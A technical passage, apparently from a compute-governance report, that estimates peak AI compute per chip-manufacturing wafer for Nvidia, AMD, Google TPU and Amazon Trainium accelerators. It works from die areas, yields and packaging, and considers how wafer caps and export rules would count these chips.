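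A GPU's power limit also affects its rated compute. The B200 row uses the version in Nvidia's GB200 servers, where each GPU can draw 1,200 watts, according to heise online's *Blackwell*. A lower-power version has a BF16 peak of 2.25 PFLOP/s. AMD sells the same chip in two versions, the MI355X (1,400 watts, 2.5 PFLOP/s) and the MI350X (1,000 watts, 2.3 PFLOP/s). Better cooling, by allowing a higher power limit, can add about a tenth to compute per wafer without any change in manufacturing.

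### B200: two dies in one package

The B200 has 2.5 times the peak BF16 throughput of the H100. Nvidia makes it on 4NP, a process in the same family as the H100's 4N, so comparing the two chips is a good way to measure how much throughput a larger package adds.

AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* notes that Nvidia did not disclose the size of a single Blackwell die. The two dies together exceed 1,600 square mm, and the reticle limit caps them at 1,716, so each measures between about 800 and 858. Assuming 814 square mm per die, the same as the H100, simplifies the comparison and introduces little error.

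One wafer then has 60 candidate dies, as with the H100, and 42 of them work. They make 21 pairs, of which 19.3 survive packaging on average. The same wafer would supply 40.7 H100s. Multiplying by the peak ratings gives 48 PFLOP/s per wafer for the B200, 20% more than the H100's 40.

The 2.5-fold gain per package therefore comes from doubling the silicon and making each die 1.26 times as fast as an H100 die. Only the faster dies increase compute per wafer, and the assumed extra packaging loss reduces that factor from 1.26 to 1.20. For the lower-power version, the gain over the H100 is 8%, well within the uncertainty about packaging.

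Redesigned cores make the dies faster. According to Tirumala and Wong, a Blackwell core performs 4,096 BF16 multiply-and-add steps per cycle, twice as many as an H100 core. The cores are also much larger. *Vera Rubin*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), lists a total of 160 Blackwell cores running at 1.90 GHz, or 80 per die. The H100 has 132 active cores on one die. Blackwell therefore performs about 21% more steps per die in each cycle, and a slightly faster clock accounts for the rest of the speed gain (calculated).

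Pairing dies need not lower yield, because the maker can test the dies first and join only good ones. Without testing, if 70% of dies worked, only 49% of pairs would have two working dies, and compute per wafer would be 30% lower than with testing.

Nvidia joins two dies because the reticle limit prevents it from making one die this big. Tirumala and Wong explain that communication within a GPU is denser, faster and more energy-efficient than communication between GPUs, and the link between the two dies carries 10 TB/s. This helps a data centre get closer to peak speed but does not raise the peak. If the number of packages were limited, switching from H100s to B200s would raise total BF16 compute 2.5-fold while using 2.1 times as many wafers. If the number of wafers were limited instead, the same switch would raise total compute by about a fifth.

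### AMD's stacked dies

AMD instead stacks eight small compute dies on larger base dies in each MI300X and MI355X. The base dies hold a 256 MB cache, the memory controllers and the external links. AMD made the compute dies on N5 for the MI300X and on N3P, a variant of N3, for the MI355X. It kept the base dies on N6, an improved version of N7, because cache and I/O circuits gain little from a newer process. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* describes the design as a bet that AMD will lose less silicon to bad connections between dies than it would to defects in larger dies.

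AMD's small dies look like a good choice if only the compute dies count. A wafer has room for 554 candidate dies of 110 square mm, which cover 86% of its surface, while the H100's 60 candidates cover 69%. Once the difference in yield is included, AMD gets about 60% more working compute silicon from each wafer than Nvidia does. The 499 good dies are enough for 62 packages, of which 57 survive packaging. One thousand working MI355Xs therefore require 17.4 N3P wafers. Their combined BF16 peak is 2,517 PFLOP/s, or 144 PFLOP/s per wafer.

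AMD's architecture paper doesn't give the size of the base dies, so including them requires an estimate. Each of the MI355X's two base dies sits beneath four compute dies, so it must cover at least 440 square mm, and the reticle limit keeps it below 858. AMD calls them "massive", so 750 square mm each is a plausible guess. At that size, a wafer would have room for 66 base dies. At 70% yield, they would supply 23 packages, of which 21 would survive. The thousand MI355Xs would then require another 47.1 wafers on N6, for a total of 64.5, and compute per wafer would drop from 144 PFLOP/s to 39.

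The base dies thus take nearly three times as many wafers as the compute dies. Even the smallest base dies that would fit, with 80% yield, would raise the result to only about 64 PFLOP/s, and the largest would lower it to about 35 PFLOP/s.

The MI300X provides more compute per wafer than the H100 if only its N5 wafers are counted, but less if the wafers for its N6 base dies are included. It provides 75 PFLOP/s per N5 wafer, while the H100, whose process belongs to the same N5 family, provides 40. Most of AMD's lead comes from small dies, since its advantage per square mm is only 22%. Including the four N6 base dies, at an assumed 375 square mm each and 85% yield, lowers the MI300X's figure to 25 PFLOP/s per wafer. With the smallest possible base dies, it would be 37, still slightly below the H100's central estimate.

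| Wafers needed for 1,000 working GPUs (calculated) | N5 family or N3 | N6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 24.5 | 0 | 24.5 |
| MI300X | 17.4 | 34.8 | 52.2 |
| MI355X | 17.4 | 47.1 | 64.5 |

For a package split across processes, the column that matters depends on which wafers are scarce or capped. A cap on N5 and newer processes would not count almost three-quarters of the wafers used for an MI355X. It would also not cover the A100, which uses the older N7 process, so a country could keep making chips of that class without limit. A cap on every logic wafer used for AI chips would cover both, but it would count an N6 wafer full of cache the same as an N3P wafer full of matrix units, which seems harsh on AMD.

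With a newer process and a redesign, AMD nearly doubled peak BF16 throughput from the MI300X to the MI355X while keeping the area of the compute dies the same. Tom's Hardware reports that AMD used fewer cores and doubled each one's throughput per cycle. AMD freed some of the area by halving peak matrix throughput in FP64, the 64-bit format common in scientific simulation, and dropping hardware support for TF32, a format once popular for AI training.

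### B300: a higher FP4 rating on similar silicon

Nvidia went further in the same direction with the B300, also called Blackwell Ultra. It is made on the same process as the B200 and has the same number of dies and transistors. According to Nvidia, its dense FP4 peak is 15 PFLOP/s, up from 10. Its BF16 and FP8 peaks are unchanged at 2.5 and 5 PFLOP/s.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists lower speeds for other formats, with FP64 falling from 40 TFLOP/s to about 1.4 and 8-bit integer speed falling by more than 90%. Chu and colleagues add that the sparse FP4 rating stayed at 20 PFLOP/s. Nvidia therefore made the FP4 hardware more useful for ordinary dense work without raising the most-advertised figure.

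The FP8 figures in the Tom's Hardware table, 4.5 PFLOP/s for the B200 and 10 PFLOP/s for the B300, are not directly comparable because the first is a dense rating for the lower-power B200 and the second is a sparse rating for the B300. Nvidia states that the B300's dense FP4 peak is three times its FP8 peak, which confirms that its dense FP8 peak is 5 PFLOP/s.

A wafer of B300s provides the same compute as a wafer of B200s in BF16 and FP8. In FP4, it provides 290 PFLOP/s, compared with 193 for the B200s (calculated).

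Nvidia's ranking against AMD also depends on which dies are counted. Peak throughput per package differs by less than 1% between the B200 and MI355X in BF16, FP8 and FP4. The B300 differs from them only in FP4, where it is about 50% faster. Per leading-edge wafer, the MI355X is ahead of both Nvidia chips in all three formats, reaching 577 PFLOP/s in FP4, partly because it uses a newer process. When its base dies are included, its FP4 figure falls to 156 PFLOP/s per wafer, about half that of the B300.

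Regulators who use a single score would see a 50% improvement from the B200 to the B300, entirely because of FP4. Under the US export rules, the B200 has a total processing performance of 40,000 in any of the three formats, and the B300 has 60,000 in FP4. On the treaty drafts' scale, a B200 would be worth 2.5 H100s and a B300 would be worth 3.8 (all calculated).

The FP4 rating matters only to the extent that developers can use the format. The evidence that they can is strongest for running finished models. Tirumala and Wong report that a 340-billion-parameter model scored 81.1 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, in both BF16 and FP4. For training, AMD has published an FP4 fine-tuning result, but fine-tuning is a much smaller job than training a large model from scratch.

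### Rubin and the MI455X

Nvidia lists its 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack, which uses its newest GPUs, as available and says server makers are shipping systems. AMD launched its newest GPU, the MI455X, on 23 July 2026, and ServeTheHome expected the first systems to ship in the fourth quarter.

Rubin keeps Blackwell's layout of two dies near the reticle limit, but moves to N3P and puts the external links on separate I/O dies. Chu and colleagues attribute its higher peak throughput to three changes: 224 cores instead of 160, a clock speed of 2.38 GHz instead of 1.90 GHz, and matrix units that do twice as much FP4 and FP8 work per cycle. Together these make Rubin 3.5 times as fast as the B200 in both formats. The matrix units do no more BF16 work per cycle than before, so Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast in that format. The extra cores and faster clock should have made it 1.75 times as fast, which suggests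 that Rubin's BF16 rating assumes a lower clock speed, about 2.18 GHz (calculated).

Nvidia marks Rubin's advertised 50 PFLOP/s in FP4 as a sparse rating, so it is not comparable with the B300's 15. Rubin's dense rating is 35 PFLOP/s. The higher speed depends on hardware that finds and skips zeros as the data arrives, so it varies with the data. Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt this approach will work well in practice.

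Rubin and the MI355X both use N3P for their compute dies, and their ranking again depends on the format. Per N3P wafer, the MI355X provides 144 PFLOP/s in BF16 and Rubin provides 77. In FP8, the MI355X provides 289 and Rubin 338, a gap too small to establish which chip leads, given the uncertainty about yield. The MI355X's BF16 lead is large enough to hold despite that uncertainty, but it would disappear if the N6 base dies were also counted.

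The MI455X moves the compute dies to N2, TSMC's first process after the N3 family. AMD lists its peak as 5.03 PFLOP/s in BF16 and four times the MI355X's in FP8 and FP4. AMD hasn't disclosed the die sizes. Each base die again carries four compute dies, so a compute die can't be much larger than 214 square mm. It is unlikely to be smaller than the MI355X's 110 square mm, since it has far more arithmetic hardware. The table uses 160 square mm, roughly the middle of that range. Chips and Cheese's *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (2026) reports that each compute die has 34 cores with 32 active, so AMD left fewer spare cores on this newer process than it did before.

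On these assumptions, a thousand MI455Xs need 27.5 N2 wafers, which gives 183 PFLOP/s per N2 wafer. But the base dies have moved from N6 to N3P, so they would now count toward a cap on N5 and newer processes. If they are about 814 square mm each, they need another 51.8 wafers, and the result falls to 63 PFLOP/s per wafer. The comparable figure for Rubin is 77 PFLOP/s, which also leaves out the separate I/O dies. The ranges overlap heavily, so neither company has a clear lead in BF16 once all the large dies are counted. AMD's use of N2 gives it an advantage only where N2 wafers are the scarce ones.

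AI systems contain other large chips besides GPUs. A rack of 72 B200s has 144 GPU dies and 18 switch chips that connect the GPUs. Tirumala and Wong put each switch chip at more than 800 square mm, also on 4NP. Including the switches adds about an eighth to the wafers needed and lowers the B200's figure from 48 to about 43 PFLOP/s per wafer (calculated). A Rubin rack also has 36 CPUs. Chu and colleagues report that each has a compute die near the reticle limit on a 3 nm process. Counting the CPUs would add a quarter to the rack's large 3 nm dies and lower Rubin's figure to about 62 PFLOP/s per wafer, before including any switches.

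## Google's TPUs

Google publishes peak speeds for its TPUs, but the last die area it disclosed was for the fourth generation, and that was only an upper limit. Per-wafer figures for its later chips are therefore less certain than Nvidia's. Ratios between two TPUs can be more reliable, and the most useful is between the v5p and the v6e, which Google sells as Trillium. At similar yields, a wafer of Trillium chips provides about twice the BF16 compute of a wafer of v5p chips from the same process family.

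The table uses the same method, units and columns as the GPU table. TPUs have no hardware for skipping individual zeros, according to StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*, so Google's ratings are already dense figures.

| TPU | Compute process | Compute-die area (square mm) | Other logic dies | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | TFLOP/s per square mm | PFLOP/s per wafer (range) |
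|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4 | 7 nm, disclosed | Under 600, bounded | None | 275 | – | – | At least 0.46 | 15 (11–21) |
| v5e | N5 family, assumed | 325, estimated | None | 197 | – | – | 0.61 | 26 (19–36) |
| v5p | N5 family, reported | 650, estimated | None | 459 | 459 | – | 0.71 | 23 (15–33) |
| v6e (Trillium) | N5 family, reported | 650, estimated | None | 918 | 918 | – | 1.4 | 45 (31–66) |
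| v7 (Ironwood) | N3 family, assumed | 2 × 550, estimated | I/O dies | 2,307 | 4,614 | – | 2.1 | 76 (42–103) |
| 8t | N3 family, reported | 750, estimated | I/O die | 1,575–3,150, estimated | 6,300, estimated | 12,600 | 2.1–4.2 | 71–141 (48–194) |

The FP8 figures for the v5p and Trillium come from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, which lists the same speed for FP8 as for BF16. Some other tables show twice as much. StorageReview's *Google Ironwood TPU a massive leap in AI inference performance*, for example, gives Trillium 1,836 under a combined heading for 8-bit integers and FP8. That is the integer speed, and using it for FP8 would halve Ironwood's apparent gain.

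Older TPUs probably tolerate fewer defects than the H100, so their yields need a different assumption. Nvidia can switch off faulty cores in an H100, but a TPU has only a few large matrix units. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) report in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* that Ironwood added a spare row to the matrix unit, so earlier TPUs presumably had none. The table's yields are based on the assumption that defects are fatal in 70% of an older TPU's die area, compared with 40% of the H100's. At the same defect density, this gives yields of about 65% for the v4, v5p and Trillium and 80% for the smaller v5e. The assumed yields for Ironwood and the 8t are 75% and 70%. If Trillium tolerated defects as well as the H100 does, its compute per wafer would rise from 45 to about 52 PFLOP/s.

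A TPU pod, the largest group of directly linked chips, also needs fewer supporting wafers than a rack of GPUs. Jouppi and colleagues explain that every TPU contains a router, so chips in a pod pass data to their neighbours without separate switch chips. Racks connect through optical switches that steer light with tiny mirrors. In a B200 rack, the switch chips add about an eighth to the wafers needed.

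### Evidence on die area

Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, list areas of under 600 square mm for the v4 and under 400 for the v4i, a smaller inference chip, both at 7 nm. They withhold the area and process for the v5e, v5p and Trillium. The v4 calculation uses the upper limit of 600 square mm, so its result is probably a little low.

Schneider and colleagues used the secret die areas to calculate manufacturing emissions and published the results, 585 kg of CO2-equivalent for each v5p and 323 kg for each Trillium. These figures can't be converted back into areas, because they cover the whole accelerator tray, including memory, and the v5p has three times as much memory as Trillium. They are compatible with dies of similar size, though. If memory explained the entire difference, each extra GiB would account for about 4 kg. Between the v4i and the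 v5e, both small chips, emissions rose by 30 kg and memory by 8 GiB, which is a similar rate (calculated).

The v4i is the best guide to the v5e's die size. The v4i has half the v4's peak, which suggests four matrix units. According to Lynskey's *Google TPUs Series — Presentation 07*, a secondary source, the v5e also has four. If Google moved to a newer process, the v5e should be smaller than the v4i's limit of 400 square mm, so 250 to 400 square mm is a reasonable range.

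The v5p's die area is harder to estimate. The chip has as many matrix units as the v4 and probably a denser process, which would shrink the die. But it also has four times as much on-chip vector memory, and connections for six HBM stacks instead of four, which would enlarge it. The estimate of 650 square mm therefore has a wide range, from 500 to 800. Trillium gets the same estimate because *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, describes its area as similar.

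Photographs provide some evidence of the size of Ironwood's compute dies. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* (2025) judged by eye that the two dies together are a little bigger than the reticle limit, which would make each at least 430 square mm. The memory stacks suggest a larger size. There are four stacks on each side of the pair, so two sit beside each die, and at Epoch AI's standard 11 mm per stack they span 22 mm. If the die's other side were 25 mm, its area would be 550 square mm, and if it were 33 mm, the longest a lithography machine can print, the area would be about 725 square mm.

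### Why early TPUs had lower peaks

The TPU v4's peak BF16 throughput was 12% below the Nvidia A100's, and the v5p's was less than half the H100's. Patel and colleagues attribute the gap to reliability targets, recommendation workloads and Google's weaker commercial incentive to advertise high peaks.

Google prefers to trade some speed for reliability, because a broken chip costs money and does no work. A slower clock keeps a chip cooler, which reduces wear. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports from a Google talk that wear roughly doubles with each 10 to 15°C rise. The v4's design fits this explanation. It has 131,072 multipliers, more than the A100's 110,592, but its peak throughput implies a clock of only 1.05 GHz, compared with 1.41 GHz for the A100 (calculated).

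The v4 is also much smaller than the A100. Both chips use a 7 nm process, but the v4 provides at least 0.46 TFLOP/s per square mm in BF16, compared with 0.38 for the A100. The v4's lower peak therefore doesn't mean that Google used silicon poorly. The v5p looks weak on this measure, at an estimated 0.71 TFLOP/s per square mm compared with 1.2 for the H100.

Recommendation models may explain some of the v5p's weakness. These models choose adverts, videos and search results by looking up small entries in enormous tables. They do little arithmetic on each entry, so extra multipliers would mostly be idle while data arrived from memory. Patel and colleagues describe such models as Google's main AI workload until 2023. Jouppi and colleagues date the change earlier, reporting that by 2022 Transformers, the networks behind language models, made up 60% of the workload and recommendation models about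 25%. Design time makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. A new accelerator takes two to three years to design and deploy, so Google would have planned the v5p, deployed in 2023, when recommendation models mattered more.

Google's SparseCores, the circuits dedicated to recommendation, typically occupy about 5% of the die. The recommendation workload probably affected the chip's design more through the balance between arithmetic and memory across the rest of the chip.

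Nvidia and AMD advertise their chips to customers who compare datasheets, and Patel and colleagues argue that both companies calculate peak ratings from the highest clock speed a chip can reach, even if only briefly. Google built TPUs mainly for its own use, so it had less to gain from high ratings. Compute per wafer calculated from peak ratings may therefore overstate GPU performance relative to TPUs, though only measured speeds can show by how much. Google's incentive is changing, since it now sells TPUs to outside companies such as Anthropic.

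### From v5p to Trillium

Trillium is the best evidence that a redesign alone can greatly increase compute per wafer. According to Patel and colleagues, Google made it on the same N5 process as the v5p, and it has a similar area but twice the peak performance. Google also enlarged each matrix unit from a 128 by 128 grid to 256 by 256. Compute per wafer would still double if both dies were 500 or 800 square mm instead of the estimated 650, although the absolute figures would change.

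Patel and colleagues credit the larger grids for the increase, but that can't be the whole explanation. A grid with sides twice as long has four times as many multipliers, so eight larger grids at the same clock would have quadrupled the peak. The arithmetic for the v5p is straightforward:

8 grids × 128 × 128 multipliers × 2 operations × 1.75 GHz = 459 TFLOP/s

Trillium's peak of 918 TFLOP/s is exactly twice the v5p's. At the v5p's clock speed, Trillium would need 262,144 multipliers, the number in four 256-by-256 grids. Two such grids would need a clock speed of 3.5 GHz, which is implausible, while eight would need 0.875 GHz. The most likely explanation is that Google doubled the number of multipliers, grouped them into fewer, larger grids, and kept the clock speed the same.

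Fitting twice as many multipliers into a similar area meant giving something up. Larger grids need less supporting circuitry per multiplier, but Trillium also has less of almost everything else:

| | v5p | Trillium |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 peak (TFLOP/s) | 459 | 918 |
| HBM capacity | 96 GiB | 32 GiB |
| HBM stacks | 6 | 2 |
| HBM bandwidth (GB/s) | 2,765 | 1,638 |
| Peak operations per byte of bandwidth (calculated) | 166 | 560 |
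| TensorCores (main processor cores) | 2 | 1 |
| SparseCores | 4 | 2 |
| Bandwidth to other chips (GB/s) | 1,200 | 800 |
| Largest pod | 8,960 chips | 256 chips |

The operations-per-byte row shows the drawback most clearly. To run at full speed, Trillium must perform 560 operations for every byte it reads from HBM, more than three times as many as the v5p. Software can do this by processing many examples together and reusing each weight, but a large model has to be spread over more chips because each one has only 32 GiB of HBM. Patel and colleagues call Trillium painful for novices and excellent value for teams that can divide their models well across chips.

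Data from Google's own fleet suggest that Trillium's extra peak throughput is hard to use. Trillium averaged about 96 TFLOP/s over six years and the v5p about 101, although Trillium's peak is twice as high. These averages were calculated by dividing each chip's lifetime emissions by its emissions per operation, both from Schneider and colleagues. This isn't a fair test of Trillium as a training chip, because Jouppi and colleagues describe it as focused on inference, which tends to leave multipliers idle. Trillium also used about half as much energy per operation as the v5p.

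Peak compute per wafer therefore did double, but some of the gain came from replacing memory connections, links and other circuits with multipliers. No published source shows how the area is divided among these parts, so the share of the gain due to the larger grids alone is unknown.

### Ironwood: a second die and FP8

Ironwood's FP8 peak is ten times the v5p's peak. *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025) describes the chip as the first TPU with two compute dies, and The Next Platform notes that it is also the first to support FP8. Both changes raise the advertised speed, but only FP8 support raises compute per wafer.

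Separating the gains requires the clock speed, which Google has not stated. Jouppi and colleagues list four grids of 512 by 512 for FP8, or 1,048,576 multipliers. With that many, the FP8 peak implies a plausible clock of 2.2 GHz. For BF16, they list four grids of 256 by 256, which would imply 4.4 GHz. No chip of this kind runs that fast, so the BF16 entry must undercount the multipliers. At 2.2 GHz, Ironwood needs 524,288 BF16 multipliers, or 262,144 per die. XPU.pub earlier inferred a clock of 1.1 GHz, but it appears to have assumed eight grids, twice the number Google later published.

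On this reading, each Ironwood die has as many BF16 multipliers as Trillium and runs them 26% faster. The tenfold increase then breaks down neatly (calculated, with the table's estimates of area and yield):

| Change from v5p to Ironwood | Effect on peak per package | Effect on compute per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many multipliers per die, as in Trillium | × 2 | × 2 |
| Second compute die | × 2 | None |
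| Clock of 2.2 GHz instead of 1.75 GHz | × 1.26 | × 1.26 |
| Die of 550 square mm instead of 650 | None | × 1.22 |
| Higher yield, helped by spare rows | None | × 1.15 |
| Greater loss in packaging | None | × 0.95 |
| FP8 at twice the BF16 speed | × 2 | × 2 |
| Total in FP8 | × 10 | × 6.7 |
| Total in BF16 | × 5 | × 3.3 |

The process can explain at most the faster clock and the smaller die, which together multiply compute per wafer by about 1.5. This is an upper estimate, because better circuit design could also produce either change. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy list AI-designed arithmetic circuits and an AI-optimised floor plan among Ironwood's features. Ironwood's use of N3 is an assumption, because Google hasn't named the process and Epoch AI places the leading chips from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD on either 3 nm or 5 nm processes. If Ironwood were on N5, all of the improvement would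 come from design.

Google Cloud explains that building the chip from two dies makes production cheaper and more efficient, though the extra packaging loss assumed here cancels part of that benefit. As with Blackwell, a single die of the same total area would exceed the reticle limit.

Epoch AI estimates that Google received about 310,000 Ironwoods and 131,000 Trilliums in the first quarter of 2026. At the yields assumed here, the Ironwoods would have taken about 9,500 N3 wafers and the Trilliums about 2,700 N5 wafers (calculated).

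### The 8t and its process

Google announced the 8t in April 2026 as its chip for large-scale training. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists its FP4 peak as 12.6 PFLOP/s but doesn't give its process or die area. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists the chip as "coming soon".

Outside sources disagree about the chip's manufacturing process. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* puts it in TSMC's N3 family. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* says it appears to be 2 nm. NAND Research's *Google Cloud* also names 2 nm and links it to late 2027.

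The 8t is more likely to use N3 than N2. Tom's Hardware reports availability in 2026, which conflicts with a date in late 2027, and Google showed complete 8t trays and racks in a talk covered by ServeTheHome. heise online also describes four memory stacks on the 8t, while ServeTheHome and StorageReview count six, which fits the chip's 216 GB of memory better. The chip's speed doesn't require N2 either. With a 750 square mm die, its estimated FP8 speed would be 8.4 TFLOP/s per square mm, less than the 10.7 that Nvidia achieves on N3P with Rubin (calculated). If the 8t uses N2, its compute per wafer will be the same, but it will need a scarcer type of wafer.

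The area estimate assumes the 8t has a single compute die, as heise online reports. One die cannot exceed 858 square mm, and three memory stacks on each side suggest a long edge of up to 33 mm. The table uses 750 square mm, with a range of 600 to 858.

Google has disclosed the 8t's peak FP4 throughput, which makes it easier to use than the other peaks. With a 750 square mm die, the 8t provides about 565 PFLOP/s per wafer in FP4 (range roughly 380 to 770). Tom's Hardware describes Nvidia's and AMD's newest chips as about three times as fast per socket. Much of that gap comes from the amount of silicon in each package, since Nvidia's Rubin has two large compute dies and the 8t has one. Per wafer, Rubin provides about 680 PFLOP/s in FP4, which is within the 8t's range.

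The 8t's FP8 and BF16 peaks must be inferred from its FP4 rating. Gupta and Mugazambi explain that FP4 doubles the throughput of the matrix unit, which implies 6.3 PFLOP/s in FP8. The BF16 peak could be half the FP8 figure, as on Ironwood, or about a quarter of it, as on Rubin and AMD's MI455X. The table shows both possibilities. If it is half, the 8t would have nearly twice Ironwood's BF16 compute per wafer on the same process family. This is possible, since Trillium made a similar jump over the v5p, but an underestimated die area would produce the same result.

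Google's claim that the 8t offers up to 2.7 times Ironwood's training performance per dollar should be interpreted with similar caution. The 8t's peak of 12.6 PFLOP/s is also 2.7 times Ironwood's 4.6, but this compares the 8t's FP4 performance with Ironwood's FP8 performance. In FP8, the 8t's estimated peak per package is only 1.4 times Ironwood's (calculated).

### Separate chips for training and inference

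Google announced a second chip, the 8i, alongside the 8t. It is for inference and for the later stages of training, in which a model generates large numbers of answers. The differences between the two show what a designer changes when a chip no longer has to do both jobs equally well:

| | 8t | 8i |
|---|---|---|
| FP4 peak (PFLOP/s) | 12.6 | 10.1 |
| HBM capacity (GB) | 216 | 288 |
| HBM bandwidth (GB/s) | 6,528 | 8,601 |
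| On-chip vector memory (MB) | 128 | 384 |
| TensorCores | 1 | 2 |
| FP4 operations per byte of HBM bandwidth (calculated) | 1,930 | 1,170 |

Training processes large batches, so the chip can reuse each weight many times and spend most of its time multiplying. A chatbot produces its answer one word fragment at a time. For each fragment, the chip must read the model's weights and stored data from the conversation so far, but it does comparatively little arithmetic. StorageReview explains that a single large matrix engine would often stall while generating text this way, so the 8i divides its arithmetic between two cores and keeps more data on the chip.

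The 8i also replaces the SparseCores with a circuit that quickly combines results from many chips. The 8t keeps its SparseCores, which help route data in mixture-of-experts models, where each word fragment uses only part of the network. According to ServeTheHome, Google argues for separate designs because circuitry that a given job leaves idle, called "dark silicon", takes up area and part of the power budget.

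The split's gain in compute per wafer is uncertain because Google hasn't disclosed the 8i's area. The 8t has a 25% higher FP4 peak than the 8i, and ServeTheHome describes it as the physically smaller chip. If the 8i's two compute dies were the same size as Ironwood's, the 8t would provide about 1.8 times as much FP4 throughput per square mm as the 8i (calculated). The 8i's extra vector memory explains little of any difference in size, because at 0.021 square micrometres per memory cell, typical of N5 and N3E, the extra 256 MB needs only about 45 square mm before wiring and control circuits.

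The 8t's advantage might disappear in FP8. According to heise online, a pod of 1,152 8i chips peaks at 11.6 million TFLOP/s in FP8, or 10.1 PFLOP/s per chip. Google gives the same per-chip figure for FP4, so either the 8i runs both formats at the same speed or one source has the wrong label. If the speeds are equal, the 8i would be about 60% faster than the 8t in FP8, and the 8t would lead only in FP4, which developers have barely begun to use for training. Tom's Hardware reports that Google designed the 8t with Broadcom and the 8i with MediaTek, so specialisation may not explain every difference between the chips.

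The 8t is still a fairly general AI chip. Gupta and Mugazambi say both chips can do the full range of AI work, and Google has since announced the 8tx, a related system for confidential inference and small-scale training. Jouppi and colleagues recall early warnings that a custom chip would become obsolete as neural networks changed. They credit the TPU's long life to a basic layout that Google has kept since 2017, even as recommendation models gave way to Transformers, which now make up 74% of Google's workload. That history suggests it is better to specialise in matrix multiplication in general than in one type of network.

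Another new system, the 8i Max, has double the compute, on-chip memory and memory bandwidth of the 8i. Google Cloud also says it fits twice the silicon into the same rack space. If each package contains twice as much silicon, the 8i Max provides about the same compute per wafer as the 8i.

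## Amazon's Trainium and other custom chips

A wafer of Amazon's Trainium3 chips provides about as much BF16 compute as a wafer of the previous generation, Trainium2, even though Trainium3 uses a newer and more expensive process. In FP8 it provides almost twice as much. The peak compute figures come from *Trainium3 Architecture* and a companion page on Trainium2, both published by Amazon Web Services. Amazon doesn't disclose die areas, so the per-wafer figures use estimated areas.

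The table uses the same method and units as the earlier tables but adds columns for FP8 and FP4. It also includes Microsoft's Maia 200. The per-wafer figures are calculated.

| Chip | Compute process | Compute-die area (square mm) | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | BF16 TFLOP/s per square mm | PFLOP/s per wafer, BF16 (range) | Per wafer, FP8 | Per wafer, FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium1 | 7 nm, reported | 750, estimated | 191 | 191 | – | 0.25 | 7 (5–12) | 7 | – |
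| Trainium2 | N5, reported | 2 × 500, estimated | 667 | 1,299 | – | 0.67 | 23 (14–33) | 44 | – |
| Trainium3 | N3P, reported | 2 × 500, estimated | 671 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 0.67 | 23 (14–33) | 86 | 86 |
| Maia 200 | 3 nm, reported | 800, estimated | – | 5,000 | 10,000 | – | – | 210 | 410 |

Trainium's sparse ratings are unusually easy to misread. AWS lists Trainium2 at 2,563 TFLOP/s with sparsity, which is nearly four times its dense BF16 peak instead of the usual double. Trainium3's sparse BF16 rating is 2,517 TFLOP/s, the same as its dense FP8 rating.

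### Estimating the die areas

The best evidence for Trainium2's die size is its package layout. *Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024) describes two compute dies, each with two HBM stacks beside it. At Epoch AI's standard 11 mm per stack, one side of each die should be about 22 mm long.

A second clue sets an upper limit on the size of the compute die. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) explains that each half of the package sits on its own reticle-sized interposer, made of an organic film instead of silicon. If the interposer measures about 858 square mm and the two memory stacks take up 242, no more than 616 are left for the compute die. Some of that must go to gaps and to a blank piece of silicon that stiffens the package. An estimate of 500 square mm per die, with a range of 400 to 620, fits both clues.

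One wafer then has 106 candidate dies. AWS mentions no spare cores, so the calculation assumes that defects are fatal in 70% of the die, as it did for Google's older TPUs. This gives a yield of about 70%, or 74 good dies, enough for 37 pairs. About 34 packages survive assembly at the 92% rate assumed for other two-die packages. That rate may be slightly too low for Amazon, because if each die were tested before the two were joined, a bad die would not waste a good one.

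Trainium2 provides 23 PFLOP/s of BF16 compute per wafer, well below the 40 PFLOP/s of the H100, which is made on the same process family. The two would be equal if each Trainium2 die measured only about 340 square mm (calculated), but that is too small to be consistent with the package evidence.

The table gives Trainium3 the same area because Patel and colleagues report that its package layout is identical and that Amazon doubled FP8 speed within the same silicon area. The evidence for Trainium1 is weaker. UncoverAlpha, an investor newsletter, gives it roughly 55 billion transistors on a 7 nm process. Nvidia's A100 has about 54 billion on 826 square mm. At the highest density of TSMC's 7 nm process, around 91 million transistors per square mm, Trainium1 would need at least 600 square mm. The table uses 750 square mm and assumes a single die.

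### From Trainium2 to Trainium3

Amazon's advertised improvement is much larger than the gain in compute per wafer. *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) advertises that the new UltraServer, a group of directly linked chips, has 4.4 times the compute of the previous one. A factor of 2.25 comes from using 144 chips instead of 64. The remaining factor of 1.94 is the FP8 gain per chip, and only this gain raises compute per wafer.

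The chip's matrix units explain why the gain depends on the format. Each Trainium chip has eight cores with one large grid of multipliers each. In BF16, the grid measures 128 by 128 on both generations. In FP8, it grew to 512 by 128 on Trainium3, twice the size of Trainium2's. Trainium3's peaks therefore come from these multiplications:

BF16: 8 grids × 128 × 128 multipliers × 2 operations × 2.56 GHz = 671 TFLOP/s

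FP8: 8 grids × 512 × 128 multipliers × 2 operations × 2.40 GHz = 2,517 TFLOP/s

The clock speeds are calculated from the peaks. They are plausible and close to each other, which supports the published grid sizes.

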